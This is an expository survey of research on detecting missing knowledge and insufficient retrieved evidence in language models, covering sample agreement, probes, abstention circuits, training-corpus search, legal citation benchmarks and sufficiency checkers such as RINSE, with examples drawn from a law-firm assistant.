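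To measure agreement across samples, you have to ask a model the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the lead author's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave dates in January, June and July, but the correct date is in autumn. In their 2026 paper, they turned this into a simple check. A model answers a question twice, the same model judges whether the two answers are consistent, and the system abstains if they aren't. They ran the check on the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test.

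| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third to two-thirds of the errors, but also some right answers. Most of the remaining errors were wrong answers that the model gave twice, which comparing answers cannot catch. The error rates are differences between published scores, so they may be off by a point. Because SimpleQA's answers are public, the test measures recall of facts the model remembers weakly more than its handling of facts it never learned.

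Stated confidence is a model's response when asked how sure it is or whether its answer is right. A model learns expressions of doubt from text, where they may have little to do with knowledge. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes an extreme case, a Classical Chinese model for which invented historical events were less predictable than real ones by a factor of 2.39. Yet the model expressed uncertainty more often on questions it could answer than on those it couldn't, because such expressions are a rhetorical convention in classical texts.

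The fourth signal comes from probes. As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A researcher records these for many questions, labels each question by whether the model answered correctly, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. The classifier can then score a new question, sometimes before the model starts to answer. Probes need access to the model's internals, so a firm that rents a model through another company's interface can't use them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether its statement is true. This seriously limits probes as lie detectors, but it matters less here because the aim is to detect whether the model has anything to recall.

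### The same signals on facts the model never saw

Most tests of these signals don't check what was in the training data, so they can't separate a fact the model forgot from one it never met. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public. They wrote multiple-choice questions from documents in that text and compared them with questions about events after March 25, 2025, when the last of the models came out. To guard against leaks, they dropped any later question that one of the three models could answer even once in 11 open-ended attempts. The smallest and largest models gave these results, in percent:

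| Measure | 7B, seen | 7B, unseen | 32B, seen | 32B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70–76 | 33–34 | 80–83 | 44 |
| Samples that gave the most common answer | 83–87 | 73–74 | 90–95 | 79–80 |
| Correct judgments of its own answers | 28–34 | 61–66 | 80–84 | 53–55 |
| Score of a linear probe | 80–83 | 61–64 | 71–78 | 51 |

Agreement between samples fell only slightly on unseen facts. The largest model chose the same option in about four out of five samples, although it was right less than half the time. Multiple choice probably inflates agreement, since a model that hasn't learned the fact can still favor one option.

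Ye and colleagues conclude that self-judgment is reliable on content seen in training and collapses on unseen content. The collapse is clear for the largest model, but "reliable" overstates how well it judged its answers on seen content. It answered 80 to 83 percent of the seen questions correctly, so it could have scored the same on self-judgment by calling every answer right. The smallest model's odd results have a similar explanation. Calling every answer wrong would have scored 24 to 30 percent on seen facts and 66 to 67 percent on unseen ones, close to its actual scores. It seems that the largest model tended to approve its answers and the smallest tended to reject them, and that neither could do much to tell right answers from wrong ones. Asking the models to reason step by step raised their confidence without making it more accurate.

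The probe on the largest model dropped almost to chance, so in this test it was a poor guide to the model's performance on facts that were never in the training text. This is discouraging, because probes can reveal knowledge that a model fails to express. For rare facts that were in the training text, a probe reached 84 percent while the model answered only 54 percent correctly. The filtering may exaggerate the probe's drop, since it kept only questions that all three models had failed.

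### Recognizing a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a more specific signal. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary, to look for patterns that were active for one group and inactive for the other across all four types of entity.

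Researchers found patterns in the models' middle layers that distinguish known from unknown entities. One was active for *12 Angry Men* and another for the nonexistent *20 Angry Men*. As a check, they tried the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity pattern was active more often, as expected.

The patterns also affect whether the model answers. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-entity pattern in the smallest model, it refused to answer almost every question, even about famous players. When they strengthened the known-entity pattern, it invented facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. The unknown-entity pattern seems to work by weakening the parts of the model that normally fetch facts about a name. The effects also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B but were smaller.

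This research concerns missing memory, but it has two limits for closed domains. The researchers sorted entities by the model's answers, not its training data, so an "unknown" entity may have appeared in that data. More seriously, the patterns respond to names, even when a lawyer is asking about a specific document. If the training data included appellate opinions that mention Judge Reyes, the model could recognize her name without having seen any of her orders. That recognition would push it toward answering a question about an order when it had no basis to answer.

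### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer. Before a model writes its first token, it gives every candidate a raw score. The researchers listed the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Don't know", and defined a margin:

Δ = highest score of any other token − highest score of an abstention token.

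A positive margin means the model is about to answer. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the margin's sign matched the model's behavior in 97.6 percent of cases. Unanswerable questions had lower margins on average, but 27 percent of them had a margin of zero or more. In those cases, the evidence against answering was often present in the model but too weak to make the margin negative.

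To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each component of the models and trained the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. A small group of components, typically about 5 percent, controlled whether the model answered or abstained. Those that promote answering tend to act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining come later and often fail to reverse the outcome. When the researchers moderately amplified the abstaining components, wrong commitments fell from 29.6 to 19.7 percent, but false abstentions, in which the model abstains on an answerable question, rose from 32.0 to 41.5 percent.

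Training a small classifier on the components' activity worked better than amplifying them. The classifier chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81.4 percent of the time, 12.2 points more than the models' own margins, and cut false abstentions to 12.7 percent. The researchers also compared methods by the probability that a random answerable question scores above a random unanswerable one, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier averaged 0.86 and a conventional probe 0.84. Semantic entropy, which measures agreement among sampled answers, averaged only 0.53, which suggests that a model can repeatedly give the same unsupported answer.

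These three datasets don't test missing memory. Two pair a question with passages that lack the answer, and the third has questions with no definitive answer, such as those about an unknowable future, so the training data couldn't have included the answers. The circuit is therefore good evidence about missing context, and a reason to think that some confabulation comes from how a model uses the signals it has. It doesn't show that the classifier would also detect a real court order that the training data omitted, and the near-chance probe results on OLMo 2 suggest it might not.

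### Searching the training text

If signals from the model are unreliable, researchers can search the training text instead. Zhang and colleagues did this for the RedPajama models, which were trained on a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. They built a suffix array, a sorted index for quickly counting how often any phrase appears in the corpus, and looked up sequences of one to five tokens from each question and answer.

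On the open-domain questions, how often a question's wording appeared in the corpus predicted a correct answer only modestly. These counts scored about 0.6 on the same scale from coin toss to perfect, and token probability always scored higher. Adding the counts to the probabilities helped a little on TriviaQA, where one classifier's accuracy rose from 77.3 to 78.1 percent, and more on NQ-Open, where it rose from 58.8 to 72.7 percent. But the NQ-Open results varied a lot from run to run, and part of the gain came from detecting cases in which the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer, which is useful but unrelated to whether a fact was in the corpus.

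The lookups also showed that ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him", are often missing from the corpus. In the NQ-Open questions, 21.1 percent of four-token sequences and 44.4 percent of five-token sequences never occur in it. If phrases about known facts are missing roughly 44 percent of the time, then finding that a phrase is missing would multiply the odds that the fact is unknown by only about 2.3, even if phrases about unknown facts were always missing.

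Searching the training data for a name can also miss passages that call the same thing something else. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the football team "Buffalo" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also returns passages about the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) marked every mention they could find of some 7 million entities in English Wikipedia and trained 12 small models on the result. For 66 to 80 percent of entities, searching by entity found more correct passages than searching by exact text. Adding aliases to the text search made it worse because they brought in so many false matches.

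The number of passages that mention both the subject of a question and its answer was the best predictor of what a model can recall, better than the subject's popularity or the number of passages about either one alone. A thousand passages about Judge Reyes are therefore poor evidence that a model knows how she ruled in a given case. One passage that gives the case and the outcome is better evidence, though not conclusive. The largest LMEnt model learned some facts that had appeared in ten passages or fewer and forgot some that had appeared in more than a thousand.

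A fact's rarity also doesn't show that a large model lacks it. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,094 questions from web pages that standard quality filters would remove from training data, choosing facts on which sources disagree. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 failed to give a correct account only 2 to 3 percent of the time, whereas a model with 2 billion parameters failed 81 percent of the time. Results from small models can therefore overstate how much public material the strongest models are missing. Every fact also had authoritative public sources, so these results are little evidence about sealed or internal documents. The three large models gave both accounts only about half the time, and a lawyer who received just one would have no hint that another existed.

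### Legal citations from memory

*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested how well 21 models remember case law without search, using about 24,000 test items based on 1,000 American court opinions. In the main task, a model reads a legal question based on an opinion and must name the cases the opinion cited. The score combines the share of the model's answers that were correct with the share of the cited cases it named. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 out of 100. SaulLM-54B, which had extra training on legal text, scored 3.8.

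The benchmark also reports a misleading-answer rate, which is the share of low-scoring responses that name a specific case instead of abstaining. It was above 94 percent for 20 of the models and 89 percent for GPT-5 mini. A real and relevant case counts as wrong if the original opinion didn't cite it, so the rate doesn't measure how often models invent cases. The prompts also told the models to list citations directly.

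The researchers then told three open models not to guess when unsure of a citation, and to say that they couldn't verify it. The misleading-answer rate on the citation tasks fell from 100 to 62.7 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 89.8 to 69.9 percent for Qwen3-14B, but only from 100 to 98.3 percent for Mistral 7B. The instruction helped two of the models abstain more, but it couldn't supply the missing citations, and citation accuracy stayed near zero for all three. Published court opinions are also an easier case than a closed domain, since many of them are on the public web and later courts cite them repeatedly.

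A model can express uncertainty about sources when asked and still cite them in its answers. Liao (2026), in *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, tested four models on questions from Taiwan's bar examination. One test gave a model the number of a civil statute and asked it to recite the text or express uncertainty. GPT-4o-mini expressed uncertainty about every statute. In another test, the models reasoned through the exam questions without being asked for citations. GPT-4o-mini cited specific articles in 89.7 percent of its responses on civil law, but only about 8 percent cited the article that governed the question.

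These two results don't strictly contradict each other, because a lawyer can know which article applies without being able to recite it, but GPT-4o-mini's low share of correct articles makes this a weak explanation. Its rate of admitting uncertainty also isn't typical. Llama 3.3 70B admitted uncertainty 92.4 percent of the time, but the Gemma and Qwen models did so only about 10 percent.

Liao then added a sentence that allowed the models to reason without naming an article if they were unsure of its number. GPT-4o-mini's citation rate dropped from 89.7 to 4.9 percent, and its accuracy on the exam hardly changed. Qwen, which was much better at finding the right article, still cited an article in 57.3 percent of its responses. The added sentence is an easy improvement, but these results don't show that the models dropped the wrong citations and kept the right ones.

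### Familiar forms with unseen content

Closed domains are also difficult because a model can know exactly what a document looks like without having seen it. After reading enough court filings, it can write a plausible docket number for any county. It can also learn from public agency manuals to write that section 4.3 of a manual the agency has never released requires a supervisor's approval within ten business days. When Gemma chose the right answer to Liao's civil-law questions but missed the governing article, it cited other articles 548 times. All of these citations had the correct format, and 42 percent were within 50 article numbers of the right one.

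Token probability is a measure that can especially overstate a model's confidence when the answer has a familiar form. Suppose a citation takes ten tokens. The model gives nine of them, such as the reporter's name and the punctuation, a probability of 95 percent each, and gives the page number 1 percent. Averaging the logarithms yields the equivalent of about 60 percent per token, which looks fairly confident even though the model was close to picking the page at random. It would be better to score only the page number, or whichever other part identifies the document.

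The same applies to agreement across samples. On one inheritance question, Gemma chose the right option in all five runs, so a check that compared only its answers would have found nothing wrong. But it never cited the governing article, and most pairs of runs had no cited articles in common. Comparing the citations would have shown that Gemma was guessing.

A builder can also check a document's date and whether it was ever public. If an order is newer than the training data, or an agency never released a manual, the system should treat the source as missing even if the model appears confident, unless a public document repeated the source's contents.

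## Checking whether the retrieved passages are enough

A model's internal signals are a poor guide to facts it never saw, but an assistant that searches can also check whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question. tianpan.co's *RAG's Dirty Secret* (2026) gives an example in which a relevant passage does not. Someone asks what the prepayment penalty on a loan is after month 36, and the search returns a passage on prepayment penalties that covers only the first 12 months. The passage is on topic and may well rank first, but it lacks the answer. If the penalty falls steadily over those 12 months, a model could easily extend the pattern and write that it has reached zero by month 36, although the contract might set any penalty for that period.

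### Defining sufficient context

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, a study they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, gave the definition that later work builds on. A question *Q* with a context *C*, meaning the text supplied with it, has sufficient context if and only if

there exists an answer *A*′ that is a plausible answer to *Q* given the information in *C*.

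"Plausible" means that *A*′ could be an answer to that question, so the answer to a question about a birthplace must be a location. The definition doesn't refer to the true answer, which a system in use doesn't have, so a context can be sufficient and wrong. For example, a forged court order that gives an outcome is sufficient context for a question about the outcome.

This also separates sufficiency from entailment, which tests whether a context supports an answer known in advance. A context that supports that answer is sufficient, but a context can also be sufficient without supporting it, for instance when it describes a different person with the same name.

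A model may combine facts from the context but not invent the links between them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born. The context would be enough if it also included the facts that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Another sentence mentioning his train from Paris to Marseille would show that he lives in France.

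Facts from different passages can combine to support an answer, so sufficiency is a property of the whole set, as *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) stresses. A system that scores passages one at a time and keeps the highest score will answer when one passage looks supportive, even if another necessary fact is missing. If it averages the scores instead, a few neutral passages can hide one that refutes the answer.

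The definition is harder to apply to questions about a whole class of documents. The appeals from Judge Reyes's rulings make "she usually refuses" look plausible, so a checker that reads only the question and the passages could easily call this skewed sample sufficient. For questions with words such as "usually", "how many" or "never", the checker therefore also needs the coverage record.

### The automatic rater

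Joren and colleagues tested whether a model could apply their definition. Human experts labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts as sufficient or insufficient. Many of the contexts named the right person or place without giving the answer. The best automatic rater was Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. The researchers gave it one worked example and told it to list the smaller questions it needed to settle, answer each, and then label the context. Its labels matched the experts' 93.0 percent of the time, and 87.0 percent without the worked example. Checking whether the context contained the text of the correct answer was right 80.9 percent of the time, but a deployed system can't do this because it doesn't have the correct answer.

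An accuracy of 93 percent on 115 pairs means about eight mistakes, and the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 87 to 96 percent. The mistakes were about evenly split, so the rater labeled some 7 or 8 percent of the insufficient contexts sufficient. That would matter more in a closed domain, where most contexts may be insufficient. Suppose a firm has 1,000 questions and the system retrieves too little for 800 of them. At these error rates, the rater would approve about 60 of those 800 contexts and 187 of the other 200, so almost a quarter of the contexts it approved would be insufficient.

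### What models do with too little context

Adding passages can make a model less willing to abstain. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports that the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, an open Google model, answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly without any context and 66.1 percent wrongly with insufficient context. The comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the 10.2 percent figure covers all the questions and the 66.1 percent figure covers only those with insufficient context, which may be harder. But abstention also fell for other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which abstained on 84.1 percent of questions without retrieval and 52 percent with it. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all raises a model's confidence.

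These are 2024 models. A clear instruction didn't stop the 12 models that Chen and colleagues tested from answering questions with insufficient evidence. They still answered between 40.0 percent of these questions (Microsoft's Phi-4) and 99.3 percent (SmolLM2, which has only 135 million parameters). Larger models didn't reliably do better. Qwen3-8B answered 61.3 percent and Qwen3-0.6B answered 53.7 percent, although the smaller model also refused more of the questions it could have answered.

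An instruction worked much better in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, a pilot by Mohammadi (2026). Each of the 30 cases had a three-part question, and in most cases the reference material covered only one or two parts. By default, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71 percent of the uncovered parts, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90 percent. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to say which parts it didn't cover, the rates fell to 0 and 6 percent. The parts of Mohammadi's questions relied on separate knowledge, so it was fairly clear which ones the material didn't cover, while Chen and colleagues often removed one fact from a chain and left the rest. That probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

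The errors that remained in the pilot were subtler. The models tended to overstate their sources, so "Many job sites prohibit bots" became a flat "no", and "most programmes require 6.5" became a required score of 6.5. In law, the difference between "most" and "all" can decide a case. The stricter of two judge models found such unsupported additions in 17 percent of Claude's answers to covered parts and 19 percent of Llama's. These rates are rough, because Mohammadi, who checked samples by hand, also found it hardest to judge whether an answer had overstated its source.

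The pilot also shows why a single label for the whole question loses information. If a borrower asks about the prepayment penalty in month 6 and in month 40, a passage on the first 12 months answers the month 6 part but not the month 40 part. A checker that outputs only "insufficient" would lead the assistant to withhold the month 6 answer. It's better to split the question and check each part.

### RINSE

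If the answering model has to detect that the passages are insufficient, the system generates a full answer before it can determine that it should have abstained. Chen and colleagues built a check that uses less compute, called RINSE ("Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence"). It scores the question and passages before any model writes an answer. It has three components, called readers, one for each way they found that evidence falls short.

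| How the evidence falls short | In the loan example | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the question has no support | The passages cover the penalty but not the months after the twelfth | Content |
| The passages are on topic but offer no answer | An article explains why lenders charge prepayment penalties | Span |
| The answer depends on several passages together | One passage refers to "Schedule B", and Schedule B is in another or missing | Latent |

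The content reader cuts the question into overlapping windows of four word pieces, moving two pieces at a time. It finds each window's best match among the passages twice, once by counting shared words, with rare words given more weight, and once with a 118-million-parameter relevance model. Each match must come from a single source, so unrelated documents can't combine to cover a window. A small classifier converts the distribution of match scores, including the weakest ones, into a single number. In the loan example, the windows around "month 36" should match poorly even though "prepayment penalty" matches well.

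The span reader is a 125-million-parameter model that selects the stretch of text most likely to answer the question or chooses "no answer". To train it on near misses, the researchers took passages that contained an answer and replaced the answering sentences with text of the same length on the same topic. The reader scores each passage by how much higher it rates the best stretch of text than "no answer", and the highest passage score becomes its final score.

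The latent reader passes the question and the five most relevant passages through Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, without generating any text. It then measures how far the layer 17 activations at the last token extend along a fixed direction. This direction is the average difference between the activations for sufficient and insufficient evidence. The method is a kind of probe meant to detect whether the passages are enough, not whether the model remembers a fact.

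RINSE can't simply add the three raw scores, because they use different scales and rise with the number of passages. The span reader, for example, has more chances to find something that looks like an answer in 20 passages than in 5. RINSE therefore subtracts the score it would expect for a set of that size, puts the results on a common scale and adds them with equal weights:

*s*(*q*, *E*) = Σ [*h*ᵣ(*q*, *E*) − *c*ᵣ(|*E*|) − *μ*ᵣ] / *σ*ᵣ.

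The sum runs over the three readers. Here *q* is the question, *E* is the set of passages, |*E*| is the number of passages, and *h*ᵣ is the raw score of reader *r*. The size correction *c*ᵣ(|*E*|) = *α*ᵣ + *β*ᵣ log(1 + |*E*|) is a trend line fitted to the training data, and *μ*ᵣ and *σ*ᵣ are the mean and standard deviation of the corrected scores. Suppose the trend for the span reader is 2.0 for 5 passages and 3.5 for 20. A raw score of 3.0 is then one point better than expected for the small set and half a point worse for the large one.

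The training sets had at most 22 passages, but some test sets had as many as 120. Extending the trend line that far overcorrected the scores, so the researchers padded training sets with passages from other questions and fitted a flatter curve for the span and latent readers. They kept the readers' weights equal because the best reader varied by dataset.

### How well RINSE works

Chen and colleagues tested their scorer, RINSE, on pairs of cases built from the same source material, one sufficient and one insufficient. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the sufficient case scores higher, with ties counting as half, so chance is 0.5. Averaged over six datasets, pairwise accuracy was 0.837 for RINSE, 0.784 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna using the rater prompt from Joren and colleagues, and 0.746 for Self-RAG, the best of ten earlier methods. RINSE took a median of 36.5 milliseconds per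 question on one GPU, though one question in twenty took more than 603 milliseconds.

RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna is less impressive than it looks, because Luna gave only yes-or-no labels and so tied on 26 to 57 percent of the pairs, depending on the dataset. A rater that ties on 40 percent of pairs can't score above 0.80, even if it gets every other pair right. Luna might have done better with a graded score. RINSE also scored lower than Luna on SQuAD 2.0, by 0.684 to 0.799. SQuAD 2.0 was RINSE's weakest dataset, and people wrote its unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones.

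NeoQA is the test closest to a closed domain, because its news stories are invented and no model could have learned them in training. On it, four methods that judge sufficiency from a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, hardly better than guessing, while RINSE scored 0.773. This is good evidence for reading the passages directly instead of relying on the answering model's confidence. The content reader alone scored higher still, at 0.799, because the invented articles contain plenty of answer-like text even after the crucial fact is removed, and this text misled the span reader.

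However, a good ranking doesn't guarantee good decisions. The researchers set a cutoff and used RINSE to decide whether to call each of the 12 answering models. The average rate of gap errors, which are answers to questions whose source is missing, fell only from 63.6 to 51.1 percent. The models also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient evidence, 78.3 percent instead of 86.1 percent. RINSE is fast enough to run on every question, but in this test it prevented only about a fifth of the gap errors.

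### Clues that give the label away

To test a sufficiency checker, researchers have to create insufficient evidence, which can introduce clues unrelated to sufficiency. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the question "When was the director of *Parasite* born?" One passage names the director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his birth year. Deleting the second passage leaves fewer passages, so a checker could get the right result by counting them. Replacing it with a passage about an award keeps the number the same, but the new passage may share fewer words with the question. Keeping both passages and asking where the director was born avoids these clues, but the wording of the new question may create another.

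The researchers measured how well such clues alone predict the label. On SQuAD 2.0, they counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count scored 0.993 when the unanswerable questions were unrelated to the passage, but only 0.573 when people had written them about the passage. Someone who used only the unrelated questions could conclude that counting shared words was an almost perfect test of sufficiency.

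Other datasets had different clues. On IIRC, a set of questions about incomplete articles, predictions based only on the number of passages scored 0.891. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, the researchers had replaced a needed passage with one from another record. The replacement typically contained 4.6 percent of the question's words, weighted by rarity, compared with 44.8 percent for the original, so looking for the passage with the least overlap scored 0.941. Adding the same 20 passages to both the original and altered sets reduced this to 0.510, but a classifier given the passages without the question still scored 0.743.

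To see how much the clues had helped RINSE, the researchers also scored only those pairs that matched on one clue.

| Dataset | What both sides had in common | RINSE, all pairs | RINSE, matched pairs | GPT-6 Luna, all pairs | GPT-6 Luna, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Lowest word overlap | 0.853 | 0.776 | 0.764 | 0.709 |
| IIRC | Number of passages | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.813 | 0.774 |
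| NeoQA | Number of supporting passages | 0.773 | 0.644 | 0.676 | 0.567 |
| MuSiQue | Text of the answer present | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.788 | 0.730 |

RINSE remained well above chance, so it doesn't depend only on these clues. But its lead on IIRC disappeared once both sides had the same number of passages, which suggests the size correction hadn't fully removed the effect of size. The matched pairs may also be harder, since GPT-6 Luna did worse on them too.

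A firm that wants to test a checker on its own collection should therefore write questions that its documents come close to answering. If an order by Judge Reyes gives only the outcome of a motion, a test question could ask for her reasons. A question about maritime law would be too easy, because nearly any method would detect that the passages were on a different subject.

A common shortcut for labeling contexts can also mislabel them. It marks a context as insufficient if the search returned none of the documents that the dataset lists as sources. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, tested this shortcut with four search methods on questions from multi-turn conversations. Among contexts without a listed source, 28 percent contained the answer anyway with the weakest method, and 72 percent did with the strongest. One question was why glucose meters don't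 react to other sugars. A retrieved document explained that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose, but the dataset had marked that document as irrelevant, so a model that answered correctly would have lost credit.

A language model labeled what the contexts contained, and it might have been too generous. To check, the researchers gave the disputed contexts to Qwen3-4B. With contexts from three of the search methods, it answered 62 to 67 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 1 percent without the documents. This is strong evidence that many of the "insufficient" contexts did contain the answer. The same mistake can happen with legal collections, because later opinions often quote earlier ones. If a test lists only the original opinion as the source, an assistant that answers from the quotation will be scored as if it had made the answer up.

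### Passages that are sufficient but wrong

A sufficiency check can work perfectly and still lead to a false answer. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) tested this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. In one condition, all five passages were on topic but lacked the answer. In another, Setiawan changed the answer in a genuine passage and mixed it with four passages that lacked the answer. For example, in a passage about who sang "I'm Gonna Run Away from You", "Tami Lynn" became "Anne Archer". The correct response in both conditions was to abstain.

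When told to abstain if the context didn't contain enough information, the models answered at most about 1 percent of the questions with missing evidence, but 41.6 percent of those with a misleading passage. The latter figure ranged from 13.6 to 74.3 percent depending on the model and dataset. In 63 percent of these answers the models repeated the name planted in the passage, and in only 3 percent did they give the correct one. When told to reason first about whether the context was sufficient, they still answered 37.8 percent of the questions with a misleading passage.

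The altered passage meets the definition of sufficiency because it supports a plausible answer, so it would be unfair to call this a failure to judge sufficiency. The models needed to check whether the passage was correct, and the prompt didn't tell them to. Setiawan didn't test frontier models, which may notice more inconsistencies, but even a perfect judge of sufficiency would accept a plausible passage that was false.

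Setiawan also tried having each model answer a second time without the passages and abstain if a confident answer from memory disagreed with the first. This reduced the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3 percent. But the answer rate with good evidence fell from 79.3 to 33.4 percent, because many correct answers from the passages also conflicted with the model's memory. In one of the six combinations of model and dataset, the model abstained on 95 percent of questions when it had no passages, so there was usually no answer from memory to compare. That would be normal in a closed domain, where a model can't use its memory to correct an order it has never seen.

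This can happen in a law firm without anyone planting a false passage, because an index may hold a draft order that the judge later changed or an emergency rule that has expired. A better safeguard is to compare the passage with another record, such as the court's register or a field showing whether a rule is still in force. If there isn't one, the assistant can give the document's date and status with the answer so the lawyer knows what to check.

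### Correct answers without sufficient context

Models often answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, which is the main objection to abstaining in every such case. Joren and colleagues found that the best models answered 35 to 62 percent of these questions correctly. They attribute most of the correct answers to knowledge from training, but not all. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess could easily be right. Sometimes the passages contained part of the answer and the model remembered the rest. In other cases, the model guessed the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, or the automatic rater had mislabeled the context as insufficient.

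To keep some of these correct answers, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence, a method they call selective generation. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and had the model judge them repeatedly. For commercial models, where that would cost too much, they asked for the two likeliest answers and a probability for each. They then used logistic regression, a simple formula for estimating a probability, to predict from the confidence and the sufficiency label whether the answer was wrong. The system abstained when the predicted risk was too high.

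Adding the sufficiency label raised the share of answers that were correct by 2 to 10 percent for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, although the gain varied with the answer rate. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the label had zero weight in the regression, so there was no gain. The rater in this experiment was weaker than the one with 93 percent accuracy. It read long contexts in chunks and labeled the whole context sufficient if any chunk was, so it could miss an answer that depended on facts from two chunks.

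This is a sensible compromise for public facts, which a model may remember and a user can look up, but it is much less useful in a closed domain. Suppose the assistant has none of Judge Reyes's orders, answers 100 questions about whether the judge granted a motion, and gets 50 right by chance. The lawyer can't tell which 50 are right without obtaining the orders, and once she has them she no longer needs the answers. She also can't cite an answer that has no source.

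The results on hand-labeled data also suggest that lucky answers are less common when a question depends on its context. On the 115 hard pairs, when the context was insufficient, five models answered only 8 to 23 percent of the questions correctly, answered 15 to 40 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The questions came from public datasets, so even these figures may be too optimistic for internal documents.

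The model's memory can still help find a source. If the model recalls a published case that the passages don't mention, the assistant can look up the citation and answer from the opinion. If the lookup fails, it can offer the case name as an unverified lead. For unreported orders or a company's internal rules, it is safer to require the passages to support every substantive part of the answer.

### Why the evidence is missing

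A low sufficiency score doesn't show which kind of gap caused it. RINSE and the automatic rater would receive the same question and passage whether the search missed the terms for month 36, a permission setting hid them, or they never existed, so each would give the same output in all three cases.

Along with a score, the checker should report what the passages cover and what they lack. For example, if it reports that they cover the penalty for months 1 to 12 but lack the terms for month 36, the system can search for those terms and check the coverage record for amendments.

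## Estimating what the search missed and what the collection lacks

Suppose a lawyer asks the firm's assistant whether an appeals court has ever reversed Judge Reyes for sending a wage claim to arbitration. The coverage record lists published appellate opinions as complete, but the retrieved passages don't contain an answer. Such an opinion may not exist, or the index may hold one that the search ranked too low to return because it refers to the judge as "the trial court" and the claim as "unpaid overtime".

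A failed search makes it less likely that the index holds the opinion, and a short calculation shows how much less. Let *h* be the probability, before any search, that the index holds a document with the answer, and let *r* be the probability that one search finds the document if it is there. If *n* searches fail, and each misses independently of the others, Bayes' rule gives

P(held | *n* failures) = *h*(1 − *r*)ⁿ / [*h*(1 − *r*)ⁿ + 1 − *h*].

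If *h* is 50 percent and *r* is 70 percent, the probability drops below 3 percent after three failed searches. But searches rarely miss independently. Suppose instead that one document in ten uses wording that none of the searches can match, and that each search finds 70 percent of the rest.

| Failed searches | Chance the index holds the answer, if searches miss independently | The same chance, if one document in ten is unreachable |
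|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 23% | 27% |
| 2 | 8% | 15% |
| 3 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 9% |

In the last column, the probability never falls below 9 percent, no matter how many times the system searches. A builder therefore has to estimate how often the search misses documents that are in the index, and how often different searches miss the same ones, to interpret a failed search. The starting value *h* has to come from outside the index.

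### Predicting failure from the results

The easiest estimate would use only the search results, with no one judging their relevance. Researchers call this query performance prediction. In *Juru at TREC 2004*, Yom-Tov, Fine and colleagues (2004) tried to predict which queries an IBM search engine would handle badly. Their group's method compares the top results of the full query with the top results of its parts. For "Reyes wage arbitration reversed", the system would also search for "Reyes", "wage" and so on separately. If the full query's top results also rank high for most of the parts, the query is probably easy. If they match only the results for "arbitration", that word has dominated the search. A model trained on earlier queries predicts a score from these overlaps.

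In 2005, the group applied the idea to missing-content detection, which means identifying queries for which the collection has no relevant document. The lawyer faces almost the same question after the failed search. But low agreement between the parts can also mean that the relevant opinion uses different words. Nor does high agreement show that the collection has an answer, because dozens of appeals may mention Reyes, wages and arbitration without answering the question.

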